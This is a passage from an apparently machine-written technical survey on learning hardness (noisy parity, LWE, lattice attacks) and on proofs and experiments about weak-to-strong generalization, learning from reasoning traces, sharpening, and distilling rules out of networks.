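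*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) showed that noise affects how hard it is to learn a function that oscillates along one hidden direction, like the slabs in Tiegel's construction. If the noise is exponentially small, lattice reduction can learn the function. If the noise shrinks only polynomially, an efficient learner would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

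Signs of hardness can mislead even when the data are noisy. One example from radio engineering is multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) detection, in which a receiver has to work out a string of +1s and −1s from noisy weighted sums of its entries, where the weights are known. Finding the most likely string is NP-hard for arbitrary weights, and sphere decoding, the standard exact method, takes exponential time on average at a fixed noise level. But if the weights are random and the noise is low enough, efficient algorithms recover the string by relaxing the problem, for example by letting each entry take any value between −1 and +1 and rounding the result. The evidence for hardness was weaker than for planted clique, because NP-hardness for arbitrary weights doesn't imply hardness for random ones.

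Low-degree predictions have failed mostly in algebraic problems, including noisy ones. The codes and polynomials in the counterexamples tolerate plenty of noise because they were designed to be decodable. Of the main assumptions, LPN is the closest to these cases, since its labels are a noisy codeword. But the code is random, and nobody has found a hidden structure that would let a decoder work. Planted clique has no comparable algebra. Wein wrote in 2025 that decades of effort had produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques well below √n, but warned against overconfidence in conjectures of this kind. The encryption scheme by Ghosal and colleagues came out after ETH had been refuted.

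### New support for noisy parity

LPN has always had weaker theoretical backing than LWE. Earlier reductions from worst-case problems applied only when the noise rate was extremely close to one half, where a label is barely more reliable than a coin toss, so they did not cover labels that are right 90% of the time.

In June 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues extended the worst-case evidence to noise rates of n^(−α), where n is the number of secret bits and α is any fixed value below 1. With a million secret bits and α = ½, only one label in a thousand is wrong. The evidence also covers higher noise rates, because anyone who can solve a noisier problem can solve a low-noise one by first flipping more of its labels at random.

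A reduction turns any efficient LPN solver into two algorithms. For every linear code, the first algorithm corrects random errors in that code, or the second distinguishes noisy words of its dual code from random strings, or both. (The dual consists of the strings that overlap every codeword in an even number of 1s.) LPN is therefore hard on average if there are codes for which both tasks are hard.

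This is a worst-case assumption, but it is less familiar than the lattice problems behind LWE, which have withstood attacks for much longer than the claim that two coding tasks are hard on the same code. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so small cases can still be easy. With 1,000 secret bits and a noise rate of 1000^(−½), about 3.2%, someone who picks 1,000 labels at random has roughly a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance that all are correct, and a large computer could make enough attempts to succeed. With a million bits, the noise rate falls to 0.1% and the chance is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

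### A quantum attack on structured lattices

There was also a scare over LWE in November 2026, when rumours spread that an AI model had broken widely used encryption. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices by an internal Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of them describes new quantum attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, an encryption standard and a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

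In theory, the attack is faster for large enough problems, but it is useless at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, saw the papers before publication and estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. Those levels are meant to make an attack about as much work as trying 2¹²⁸ keys, so exhaustive search would take less work. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack and considers it an open question whether a quantum computer could ever break the standards this way.

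ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with a repeating algebraic pattern, which keeps their keys short. The panel found no better quantum attack on encryption based on less structured lattices, and no new attack on either kind for ordinary computers. Tiegel's result on halfspaces and that of Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues rest on assumptions about general lattices and ordinary LWE, which don't have the algebraic pattern, so the attack doesn't affect them.

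## Proofs that a strong representation makes recovery easy

In the problems that researchers have proved hard, the answer is hidden in the raw inputs, either in a few positions of a long string or along one direction among thousands. But a strong model has already processed its inputs, and its representation may make the answer easy to find. Since 2024, several groups have proved that weak-to-strong generalization succeeds under assumptions of this kind. In most of their theorems, the strong model's features stay fixed, and training only fits a simple function of them.

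### Errors that the features cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks with numerical answers, such as scoring an essay. They measure error as the mean squared difference from the truth. The supervisor can be any function at all. The student is whichever function in a given set comes closest to the supervisor's answers, and every function in the set takes the strong model's features as its input. The theorem assumes that this set contains the truth and that it is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The linear functions of fixed features form a convex set. Then

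student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

The proof treats functions as points in space, with the mean squared difference as the squared distance between them. Let W be the supervisor, S the student and T the truth. Expanding the square gives

‖W − T‖² = ‖W − S‖² + ‖S − T‖² + 2⟨W − S, S − T⟩

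where ⟨ , ⟩ is the average product over inputs. The bound follows if the last term isn't negative. If it were negative, moving a short way from S towards T would bring us closer to W. Convexity keeps that intermediate point in the set, because S and T both belong to it. But S is already the closest point to W in the set, so the term can't be negative. In geometric terms, the angle at S is at least a right angle, and the bound is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

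For example, suppose each essay has two independent properties, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the true score is a. The supervisor's score is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5ab, so its error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.50. If the student fits a linear function of a and b to the supervisor's scores, the best fit is 0.6a + 0.3b. The misfit is 0.5² = 0.25, and the student's error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, which matches the formula.

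The student avoids the ab error because its features can't express it, but it copies the b error in full. It closes half the gap in squared error between the supervisor and the truth, and neither more labels nor more computing would close the rest. A PGR of 0.5 can therefore arise without any computational difficulty. If ab were also a feature, the student would copy the supervisor exactly, with zero misfit, so a richer representation can make the outcome worse.

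The training step is ordinary least squares. With 1,000 features and 100,000 labels, it takes about 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, or a few seconds on a typical computer. When the features express the truth only up to a squared error of ε, and the student is trained on n labels, the bound gains terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4).

These terms can matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained a model of molecules on labels from eight weaker models and used the bound to predict which supervisor would produce the best student. The prediction was right on two of three datasets. On one of those two, the bound for the chosen student was −0.89, although an error can't be negative, and the actual error was 1.39.

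The theorem doesn't cover classification, and the assumption about the truth is harder to meet there. If answers are +1 or −1, a supervisor that is wrong on 10% of questions has a mean squared error of 0.4. If the features are Gaussian and the truth is the sign of one of them, the best linear function still has a squared error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The √ε term is then about 0.6, ignoring constants, which is larger than the supervisor's own error, so the bound is useless. The student might still classify well, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will. The assumption holds if some direction in the representation takes only two values, one for true statements and one for false.

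Least squares is fast whatever mistakes the supervisor makes. But *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) notes that, on the same features, it is still hard to find a halfspace that agrees with arbitrary labels nearly as often as the best halfspace does when the distribution of inputs is unrestricted.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the misfit bound to a loss based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The proof makes an extra assumption about the models' confidence. For classification, the paper proves that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training the student reduces this disagreement, and the smaller it gets, the less the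 student can improve on the supervisor.

### Accurate supervisors and useful ones

The same geometry shows that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that when the student is the best linear fit, its error consists of the part of the truth that its features can't express and the part of the supervisor's error that they can. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if the larger component of their error lies outside the student's features, and 6 otherwise.

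Unlabelled data can't always show whether a student will do better than its supervisor. Li and Cai take three independent properties u, z and v, each +1 or −1, and a student whose features are u and z. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student does worse. If the truth is −½u − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student does better. The inputs and the supervisor's answers are identical in both cases, so someone without correct labels could not tell them apart, however much data or computing they had.

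A few correct labels can be enough to find the best weighting of several supervisors. The number of labels needed depends on the number of unknown quantities, which is at most one less than the number of supervisors (so at most four for five supervisors), however many features the student has. This works for questions that someone can answer reliably, but ARC's problem concerns questions that nobody can.

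### Mistakes that are costly to copy

For classification, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace convexity with assumptions about neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. They assume that the student is robust, meaning that it gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also assume that the data satisfy an expansion condition. If a set of inputs makes up a share p of a class's correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up more than c × p of that class's mislabelled inputs. This condition has to hold only for sufficiently large sets that the student's answers could pick out.

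Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of a class, c is 0.8, and a perfectly robust student is right on 95% of the correctly labelled inputs. The student is then also right on their neighbours, which include at least 76% of the mislabelled inputs, so it is wrong on less than 9% of the class. A perfectly robust student can't copy all of the supervisor's labels, because it would then be right on every correctly labelled input but wrong on all their mislabelled neighbours.

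Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more. Their student was instead a linear classifier trained on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. Among the negative reviews that received a label, the supervisor mislabelled 11%, and the student mislabelled at most 4% in five runs. Measured expansion for these reviews was about 0.85. For positive reviews it was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the supervisor, with a worst error of 35% against the supervisor's 33%. On reviews that the supervisor left unlabelled, the student's worst errors were 16% and 29% for the two classes.

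The theorem applies to any robust classifier that fits the weak labels well enough, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Checking the expansion condition is also a problem. A moderate sample contains enough information to estimate expansion, but the estimate requires finding the set with the fewest neighbours. Doing so exactly over all subsets is coNP-complete, so it has no efficient algorithm unless P = NP. Whether an efficient method exists for the sets that matter here is an open question. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier repeatedly on different samples and took the lowest expansion they found, which can be an overestimate if no run finds the worst set.

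### Labels little better than coin tosses

A supervisor whose own accuracy is close to chance can still train an accurate student. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a supervisor trained on n correct labels. That is too few for the number of features it has, so its accuracy tends to 50% as the problem grows. The supervisor then labels m new inputs, where m is larger than n. The student has more features than labels, and it learns the linear function with the smallest weights that fits every weak label exactly.

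In Wu and Sahai's setup, the features are Gaussian. A few have high variance, the rest have low variance, and the true label is the sign of one high-variance feature. The important features stand out less in the supervisor's representation than in the student's. The supervisor has only some of the student's features, so the student can express the supervisor's rule perfectly. Wu and Sahai nevertheless prove that the student's accuracy tends to 100% if m is above a threshold and to 50% if m is below it.

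On a new input, the student's output is λ times the true feature plus independent noise, with the feature and the noise both scaled to variance 1. Its accuracy is ½ + arctan(λ)/π, which gives 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. The supervisor's rule has a small component in the right direction, and its errors are spread thinly over many low-variance features. Fitting with the smallest possible weights favours high-variance features, so the correct component grows faster than the errors as the number of labels increases.

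The student's weights have an exact formula, and computing it takes on the order of m²d steps for m weak labels and d features. With 1,000 labels and a million features, this is about 10¹² steps. PCA can't find the high-variance features in this setting, even with all the unlabelled inputs. The weak labels therefore let an efficient method succeed where a standard unsupervised one fails, much as labels do in the sparse classification problem of Yi and colleagues. In some settings, training the strong model directly on the n correct labels also fails.

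But the result assumes that the truth lies along a high-variance feature. Wu and Sahai say that this rarely holds exactly in practice, and they would expect accuracy to move between intermediate levels when it doesn't. The theorem also has an upper limit on m. With gradient descent, Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features.

### Stopping before the student copies

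Training time can also prevent copying. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses a set-up from Medvedev and colleagues (2025) in which both models are two-layer networks. The first layer is random and fixed, so training the second layer with squared loss is again convex. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and learns the truth as well as its size allows. The student, which has unlimited neurons, then trains on the supervisor's answers.

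The student first learns the simpler components of the supervisor's answers, meaning those of low polynomial degree. If training stops once the student has learned the components that make up the truth, it hasn't yet learned most of the supervisor's errors, which lie in more complex components. If training continues, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor's answers, including the errors.

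Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can't be less than the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Oliveira and Paquette showed that stopping training at the right time brings the error down to the order of this square when the true function has a single degree, if the network's random features behave like Gaussian ones. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would fall to about 0.01. The right stopping time depends on the true function's degree, which someone without correct labels may not know. If the function combines several degrees, they can require different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller.

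Several related results for linear models also depend on something that stops the student from copying everything:

- According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student with fewer training steps can filter out the supervisor's noise in minor directions.
- *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if the supervisor's error comes mainly from the accidents of its training sample, some student can always reduce that error at a faster rate as data grow.
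- In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student has the same capacity and training rule as the supervisor and trains to convergence, but it sees too few labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly.

In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student is a convolutional network that learns its own features rather than using fixed ones. Oliveira and Paquette report that early stopping helps in this setting too when data are abundant.

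### Concepts inside the model

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats the target as one of several concepts that the strong model already mixes in its answers. One example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, a weak model answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A strong model may know the fact and be able to talk like a pirate, but it normally uses other styles.

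In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear rule, and the strong model uses each rule with a fixed probability. Fine-tuning fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η keeps the result close to the strong model's usual answers. The weak labels and the usual answers are both biased, so any compromise between them is biased too. If their squared biases are B and C respectively, the expected error is at least (B + η²C)/(1 + η)². When B and C are both 0.2, the expected error is at least 0.1 for every η, regardless of the amount of data.

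Another method, refinement, puts weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt and has it answer each training question again. In the Billy the Kid example, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and named Paul Newman. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model infers the concept from the examples by Bayesian reasoning and treats the examples as independent. The weight on wrong concepts then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, even if the examples contain factual errors. If the right concept starts with a probability of 1% and each example reduces the relative weight of the wrong concepts by about 10%, about 92 examples reduce the error from wrong concepts to 0.01, ignoring constants.

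A more general analysis is less favourable to refinement. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that neither fine-tuning nor refinement is consistent, meaning that neither converges to the truth as the amount of data grows. Refinement fails because the strong model doesn't know how the weak model errs, and generally leaves some weight on the wrong concepts. They then give a method that is consistent:

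1. Fit a mixture model to the strong model's answers to learn how it behaves under each concept.
2. Fit another to the weak model's answers on the target task to learn how often each concept applies there.
3. Match the concepts in the two mixtures by similarity.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the frequencies learned from the weak model.

The proof requires that different mixtures never produce the same data, and that the weak model's versions of the concepts are close enough to match correctly. Even then, the guaranteed error can shrink slowly. In one regression case it shrinks as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

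This is the closest these positive results come to a statistical-computational gap. The consistent method needs the mixture with the highest likelihood, but the likelihood can have many local peaks, so climbing from one starting point may miss the highest. Somerstep and colleagues describe oracle methods as computationally intractable, but they don't prove that every efficient method fails.

In a small experiment, they replaced the likelihood search with K-means, a fast clustering method, and used it to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas fine-tuning reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly. But two distinct personas are probably easy to separate. Subtly different concepts could be more like the Gaussian classes with unknown covariance, for which Davis and colleagues conjectured a gap.

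### Where the search went

Fitting a convex loss on fixed features is easy, because every downhill path leads to the best fit. The noisy parity problem shows how much this depends on the features. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 10 secret positions among 1,000, a strong model computes the secret parity of each string along with 999 unrelated features. An extractor can compare each of the 1,000 features with 100 labels, 10% of which are wrong. The parity agrees with about 90 of the labels, and each unrelated feature agrees with about 50. The extractor needs 100,000 comparisons, and its chance of choosing an unrelated feature is below one in a thousand.

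If the 1,000 features are just the bits, the problem is as hard as before, because no linear function of the bits correlates with the parity and least squares can't recover it. Adding features without knowing which bits matter doesn't help much either, because it would take a separate ten-bit product for each candidate set. In Oliveira and Paquette's networks, a supervisor needs more than about d^k neurons to learn a true function of degree k in d dimensions. For a ten-way product of 1,000 inputs, d^k is 10³⁰.

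The theorems therefore assume features that already solve the computational problem. Pretraining has to produce those features first, possibly with far more data and computing than the extractor has. Leaving this work to pretraining is reasonable for elicitation, because ARC's problem starts with a model that already has the information. But a model can compute an answer without making it a linear function of the features that the extractor sees. If the answer were the parity of ten features, an extractor with noisy labels would again face a hard search.

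Weak labels alone can't show whether the features express the truth. Li and Cai point out that if the truth changes and every supervisor's error changes by the opposite amount, the supervisors' answers all stay the same.

Good features can also make the wrong answer easier to find. If the wrong labels in the parity example came from the supervisor's mistaken beliefs, and another of the 1,000 features recorded those beliefs, that feature would match all 100 labels, so the same quick comparison would pick it.

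## Proofs and small experiments on signals richer than labels

An extractor can avoid a long search when the representation already contains the answer. It can sometimes also avoid one when the supervisor supplies more than final labels, such as the steps that lead to each label.

### Learning a parity one step at a time

Suppose a label is the parity of k bits out of d. Each statistical query can rule out only a limited number of the sets of k bits. For a fixed k, the number of sets grows as d^k, and so does the number of queries needed. With k = 6, increasing d from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of queries by about 70.

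In the earlier example with 10 secret positions among 1,000, the supervisor could also report running parities: the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on up to all ten. Two consecutive parities differ exactly when the newly added bit is 1, so the learner can find each position by checking which of the 1,000 input bits matches the difference across examples. This takes ten searches through 1,000 positions instead of one search through 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

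This works even if the supervisor makes mistakes. Suppose each step goes wrong 10% of the time and errors carry forward into later totals. The final label is then right only about 55% of the time, but each difference still matches the right position 90% of the time and any other position about half the time. With 100 examples, the chance of picking even one wrong position is below 1%.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that neural networks can benefit in this way. In their task, half of the d input bits determine the label. Their supervisor gives the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, so each intermediate label is the parity of just two earlier values. A simple recurrent network, which reads the bits and then writes the intermediate labels in order, learns the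 task in a polynomial number of training steps. Without the intermediate labels, gradient descent on the full expected loss needs exponentially many. (That lower bound doesn't cover training on random samples, where specially constructed starting weights can make parities learnable.)

After training, the network has to rely on its own intermediate results, so a mistake at one step can cause mistakes at later ones. But its final error rate is at most the sum of its error rates at each step. With 128 relevant bits there are 127 steps, so an error rate of 0.01% per step keeps the final error rate below 1.3%.

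Wies and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. A transformer the size of the language model BERT-base learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

The theorem extends to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, if the supervisor labels every elementary operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. However, a supervisor who can label every operation must already know how to do the computation. If nobody can answer a question, only the strong model could supply the steps, and the theorem assumes the steps are correct. Wies and colleagues left open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels would help as much.

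### Correct steps from several sources

Even correct reasoning steps can be useless if they come from people who reason differently from one another. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning traces, the sequences of steps that lead to an answer. In its main example, a rule generates a trace one bit at a time, and each new bit depends on whether a weighted sum of the preceding bits reaches zero. If all the traces come from one such rule, linear programming quickly finds weights that reproduce them, but learning the same function from final answers alone is hard under cryptographic assumptions.

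Two sources are enough to make learning hard again. Suppose both always reach the right answer, but the first source's intermediate results are all 1 whenever the answer is 1, and the second's are all 0 whenever the answer is 0. If the first handles only questions whose answer is 1 and the second handles the rest, anyone could write out the traces from the answers, so the traces add no information. The learner still faces the original hard problem, even though it is told which source wrote each training trace.

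Assigning sources to questions at random doesn't necessarily help. Joshi and colleagues construct a function that several sources compute by running the same list of checks, with each source starting at a different place. When the answer is 1, exactly one check succeeds. If the learner doesn't know which source wrote a trace, the success appears at a random place and reveals only that the answer is 1. A modest number of traces known to come from one source would be enough to learn the function, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from the mixture, however many traces it has. The number of sources in this construction has to grow slowly with the size of the problem.

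Both results hold under either of two assumptions. The first is that certain lattice problems have no subexponential quantum algorithm. The second is that some functions whose output bits each depend on a fixed number of input bits produce output that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random.

The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose which examples to get traces for and each batch of traces comes from one source. The learner trains a predictor on each batch, gives more weight to the examples the predictor gets wrong, and asks for a new batch. A weighted vote of the predictors can reach any desired accuracy. The number of traces per batch doesn't depend on that accuracy, and the source can change from one batch to the next.

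Noisy parity remains easy even without this control. Suppose every source adds up the same ten secret bits, but each uses its own one of the 3,628,800 possible orders. An adversary may even choose the order for each example after seeing all the inputs. The differences between consecutive totals are still the ten secret bits, apart from noise, so adding them up gives roughly the number of secret bits that are 1, whatever the order. The algorithm then picks the ten input bits most correlated with this sum.

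In the example with 1,000 positions and 10% noise per step, about 1,500 examples would reduce the chance of failure to less than one in a thousand. That is 15 times as many as with a fixed order, but the computation still takes only a few million operations. In general, if each step goes wrong with probability η, the algorithm needs on the order of k log d / (1 − 2η)² examples. Joshi and colleagues prove that this is close to the minimum when the orders are random.

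They also trained four-layer transformers on noiseless traces for 100-bit strings with 50, 75 or 90 relevant bits. The transformers learned to predict the final parity whether the traces came in random orders or a fixed order. The number of examples needed for 95% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits when the orders were random, but hardly changed when the order was fixed.

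### Half-trained networks as teachers

Neural networks can learn small parities from labels alone, using about as much computation as the statistical query bound predicts. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, where 2, 3 or 4 of the bits determined the label. They also varied the starting weights, the loss function and the number of examples per step. For every combination, the network solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts, using at least one of the four learning rates tested.

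In most runs, a network's accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is, on average, slightly different for the relevant bits. Training gradually amplifies this difference, long before the error rate improves. If the networks had been guessing at random, some would have succeeded almost at once, but none did in a million runs.

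The lower bound still holds despite this hidden progress. On small problems, the number of steps grew as a power of the string's length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits, and the exponent was larger for longer strings. With 10 relevant bits out of 1,000, a strong model trained only on such labels would be very unlikely to learn the answer either.

A network that is partway through the search can still help another network finish it. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher with 50,000 neurons to compute the parity of 6 bits out of 100. Its accuracy jumped from chance to near perfect between about 9.7 million and 10.8 million training steps. They then trained students with only 100 neurons, first on the answers of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained teacher) for a million steps,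 then on the answers of the finished teacher. The students reached 100% accuracy when the checkpoint came from the middle of the jump, at 10.2 million steps, but not when it came from the beginning or end.

The helpful information was in the teacher's mistakes. Correct parity labels are not correlated with any single bit, but midway through the jump the teacher's answers were noticeably correlated with each of the six relevant bits, which let the student find them one at a time. These correlations faded as the teacher improved.

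Panigrahi and colleagues prove a version of this result for simplified training. With a suitable checkpoint, a student with m neurons can identify the relevant bits from on the order of k² log m examples. For this problem that is a few hundred, ignoring constants, while learning from correct labels takes on the order of d^(k−1), or 10¹⁰. A fully trained teacher with error rate ε may leave correlations of about size ε, but using them takes about 1/ε² examples, or 100 million if the teacher errs once in 10,000 answers.

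They suggest that something similar could explain weak-to-strong generalization, since the less accurate teacher produced the better student. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, though, the supervisor was a smaller model, not a copy of a larger one saved at the right moment. The parity experiment also needed correct labels, because it used the teacher's accuracy to find that moment.

There may be other ways to recognize a good checkpoint to teach from. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar, the best checkpoint for teaching was the one whose predictions depended most on nearby words. One can measure this dependence by hiding those words and seeing how much the predictions change. Teaching with a series of checkpoints also improved accuracy at filling in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books.

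### Good answers with low probability

An extractor can ask the strong model the same question many times instead of training on labels or traces. This helps if the model sometimes produces a good answer and someone, or the model itself, can recognize it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* to explain how a model can improve by training on its own output. This process, which they call sharpening, can't add information, but it can make information the model already has easier to extract.

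The simplest version scores each answer by the probability that the model gives to it. Calculating this probability is quick, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Sharpening therefore works by sampling:

1. Draw a number of answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

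Once the best answer's probability rises above one half, choosing the most probable next word (or piece of a word) at each step is certain to produce it.

The number of samples needed to find the best answer depends on how often the original model gives it. If the answer's probability is 1 in 100, 459 samples give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, but if its probability is 1 in 10⁹, the same chance takes about 4.6 billion samples. At 1,000 samples per second, a single question would take about half a second in the first case and 53 days in the second.

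Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable in general for algorithms that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities. The total number of samples must grow almost in proportion to the coverage coefficient, the average of 1/p over questions, where p is the probability of the best answer. Sampling and fine-tuning comes close to this limit. Rare hard questions can dominate the average. If p is 1 in 100 for 99% of questions and 1 in 10⁹ for the rest, the coefficient is about 10 million, although a few hundred samples per question are enough if failing on the hard 1% is acceptable.

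In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi examine the same issue for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. There too, how hard good answers are to find depends on the probability that the base model (the model before this training) gives them.

The lower bound doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights, and it can fail for algorithms that deliberately explore answers the base model rarely gives. Huang and colleagues prove that exploration can replace the coverage coefficient with a measure of how complex the set of possible models is. This measure is sometimes much smaller, but in the worst case exploration brings no improvement.

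In their experiments on seven language models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than the usual method of picking the most probable next word at each step. This can work only if probable answers tend to be correct, as they were when Phi-3.5-Mini solved mathematics problems. On a question that most people get wrong, the most probable answer could be the popular mistake, and sharpening would then make the model give it more consistently.

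A weak supervisor could instead choose among the samples, but it must be very accurate if good answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If 1 in 100 samples is good, about half of the accepted answers are good. If only 1 in 10⁹ is good, the supervisor accepts about 10 million bad answers for every good one.

Choosing the correct candidate can be hard even when there are only two. In the two-source problem of Joshi and colleagues, an efficient learner can train one predictor on each source's traces, and almost always at least one of the two traces they produce is correct. But under the same cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can beat chance by any fixed margin when predicting the final answer.

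### Revealing part of a solution

An answer can be very unlikely just because it has many steps. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole solution right about once in a billion attempts. But if the supervisor provides the first 29 steps, the model needs only about two attempts to complete the last. Once it has learned to do that reliably, the supervisor can hide the 29th step as well, and so on. Under these idealized conditions, the model does 30 searches of about two attempts each instead of one search of about a billion.

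Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. The method reveals the beginning of a known solution to each problem and rewards the model for completing it correctly. If the average reward is too low, the method reveals more of that solution next time, and otherwise less.

The experiment tested the method on a chain of parities. Given 16 input bits, the model had to write 16 pairs of bits. It could choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second had to be the parity of three bits: the free bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random output in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, and 1,024 solved examples. The reward was 1 for a correct output and 0.1 for one that only had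 the right format.

Fine-tuning on the examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never exceeded a reward of 0.1. With partly revealed solutions, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method that also revealed parts of solutions, but without adapting to the model's progress, reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

The method also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems when Amani and colleagues applied it to base models. Neither method helped models already trained to follow instructions. Amani and colleagues suggest that such models have too little uncertainty left for exploration to be useful. Their method needs complete, correct solutions to its training problems, so a supervisor could use it directly only on questions that people can already solve.

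## Results on reading the weights and on questioning the model

The lower bound that Huang and colleagues proved for sampling doesn't apply to someone who can read a model's weights. Whether that person can recover the model's knowledge efficiently depends on how the network stores it.

### Copying a rule out of a network

Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that gives nearly the same answers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) compares distillation with learning. A learner sees the source model's answers on random inputs and has to find a rule that agrees with the source on most new inputs. A distiller has the same task but also has the source model itself, so distilling is never harder than learning and is sometimes much easier.

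The main example is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single input bits until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose a network computes the same function as some small tree, but nobody knows the tree. Boix-Adserà proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can extract it if the network has the linear representation property. For every partial path g through the tree, such as "bit 17 is 1 and bit 40 is 0", there must be weights w, of bounded size, with

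w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x

where φ(x) is the vector of the network's internal features, and g(x) is 1 if x follows the path and 0 otherwise.

The property lets a search build the tree one question at a time. Linear regression on the features can check whether suitable weights exist for a candidate path. If they don't, neither that path nor any longer path that begins with it is in the tree, so the search can discard them all at once.

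For a tree with 1,024 leaves on 1,000 input bits, ignoring constants in the exponents, the best known method for learning from random examples takes about 10³⁰ steps. The best earlier method that can query the network but not look inside it takes about 10¹⁶ steps when the inputs are uniformly random. For uniformly random inputs, the new algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of bits, leaves and features. For other distributions it also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth, so deep trees are still slow to extract. Boix-Adserà used the algorithm to extract trees from deep networks trained on data that a tree had labelled.

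Distillation can also need far less data. If the simple class always contains an almost perfect copy of the source, the number of samples needed for an error of ε with probability 1 − δ is of order (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For 1% error and 99.9% confidence, that is about 700, ignoring constants, whatever the number N of candidate rules. The ln N term in the usual learning bound disappears because the samples aren't needed to identify the source, only to show which inputs are common. The second theorem doesn't give an efficient algorithm. If the class contains no near-perfect copy, finding the best imperfect one can be impossible with any finite number of samples.

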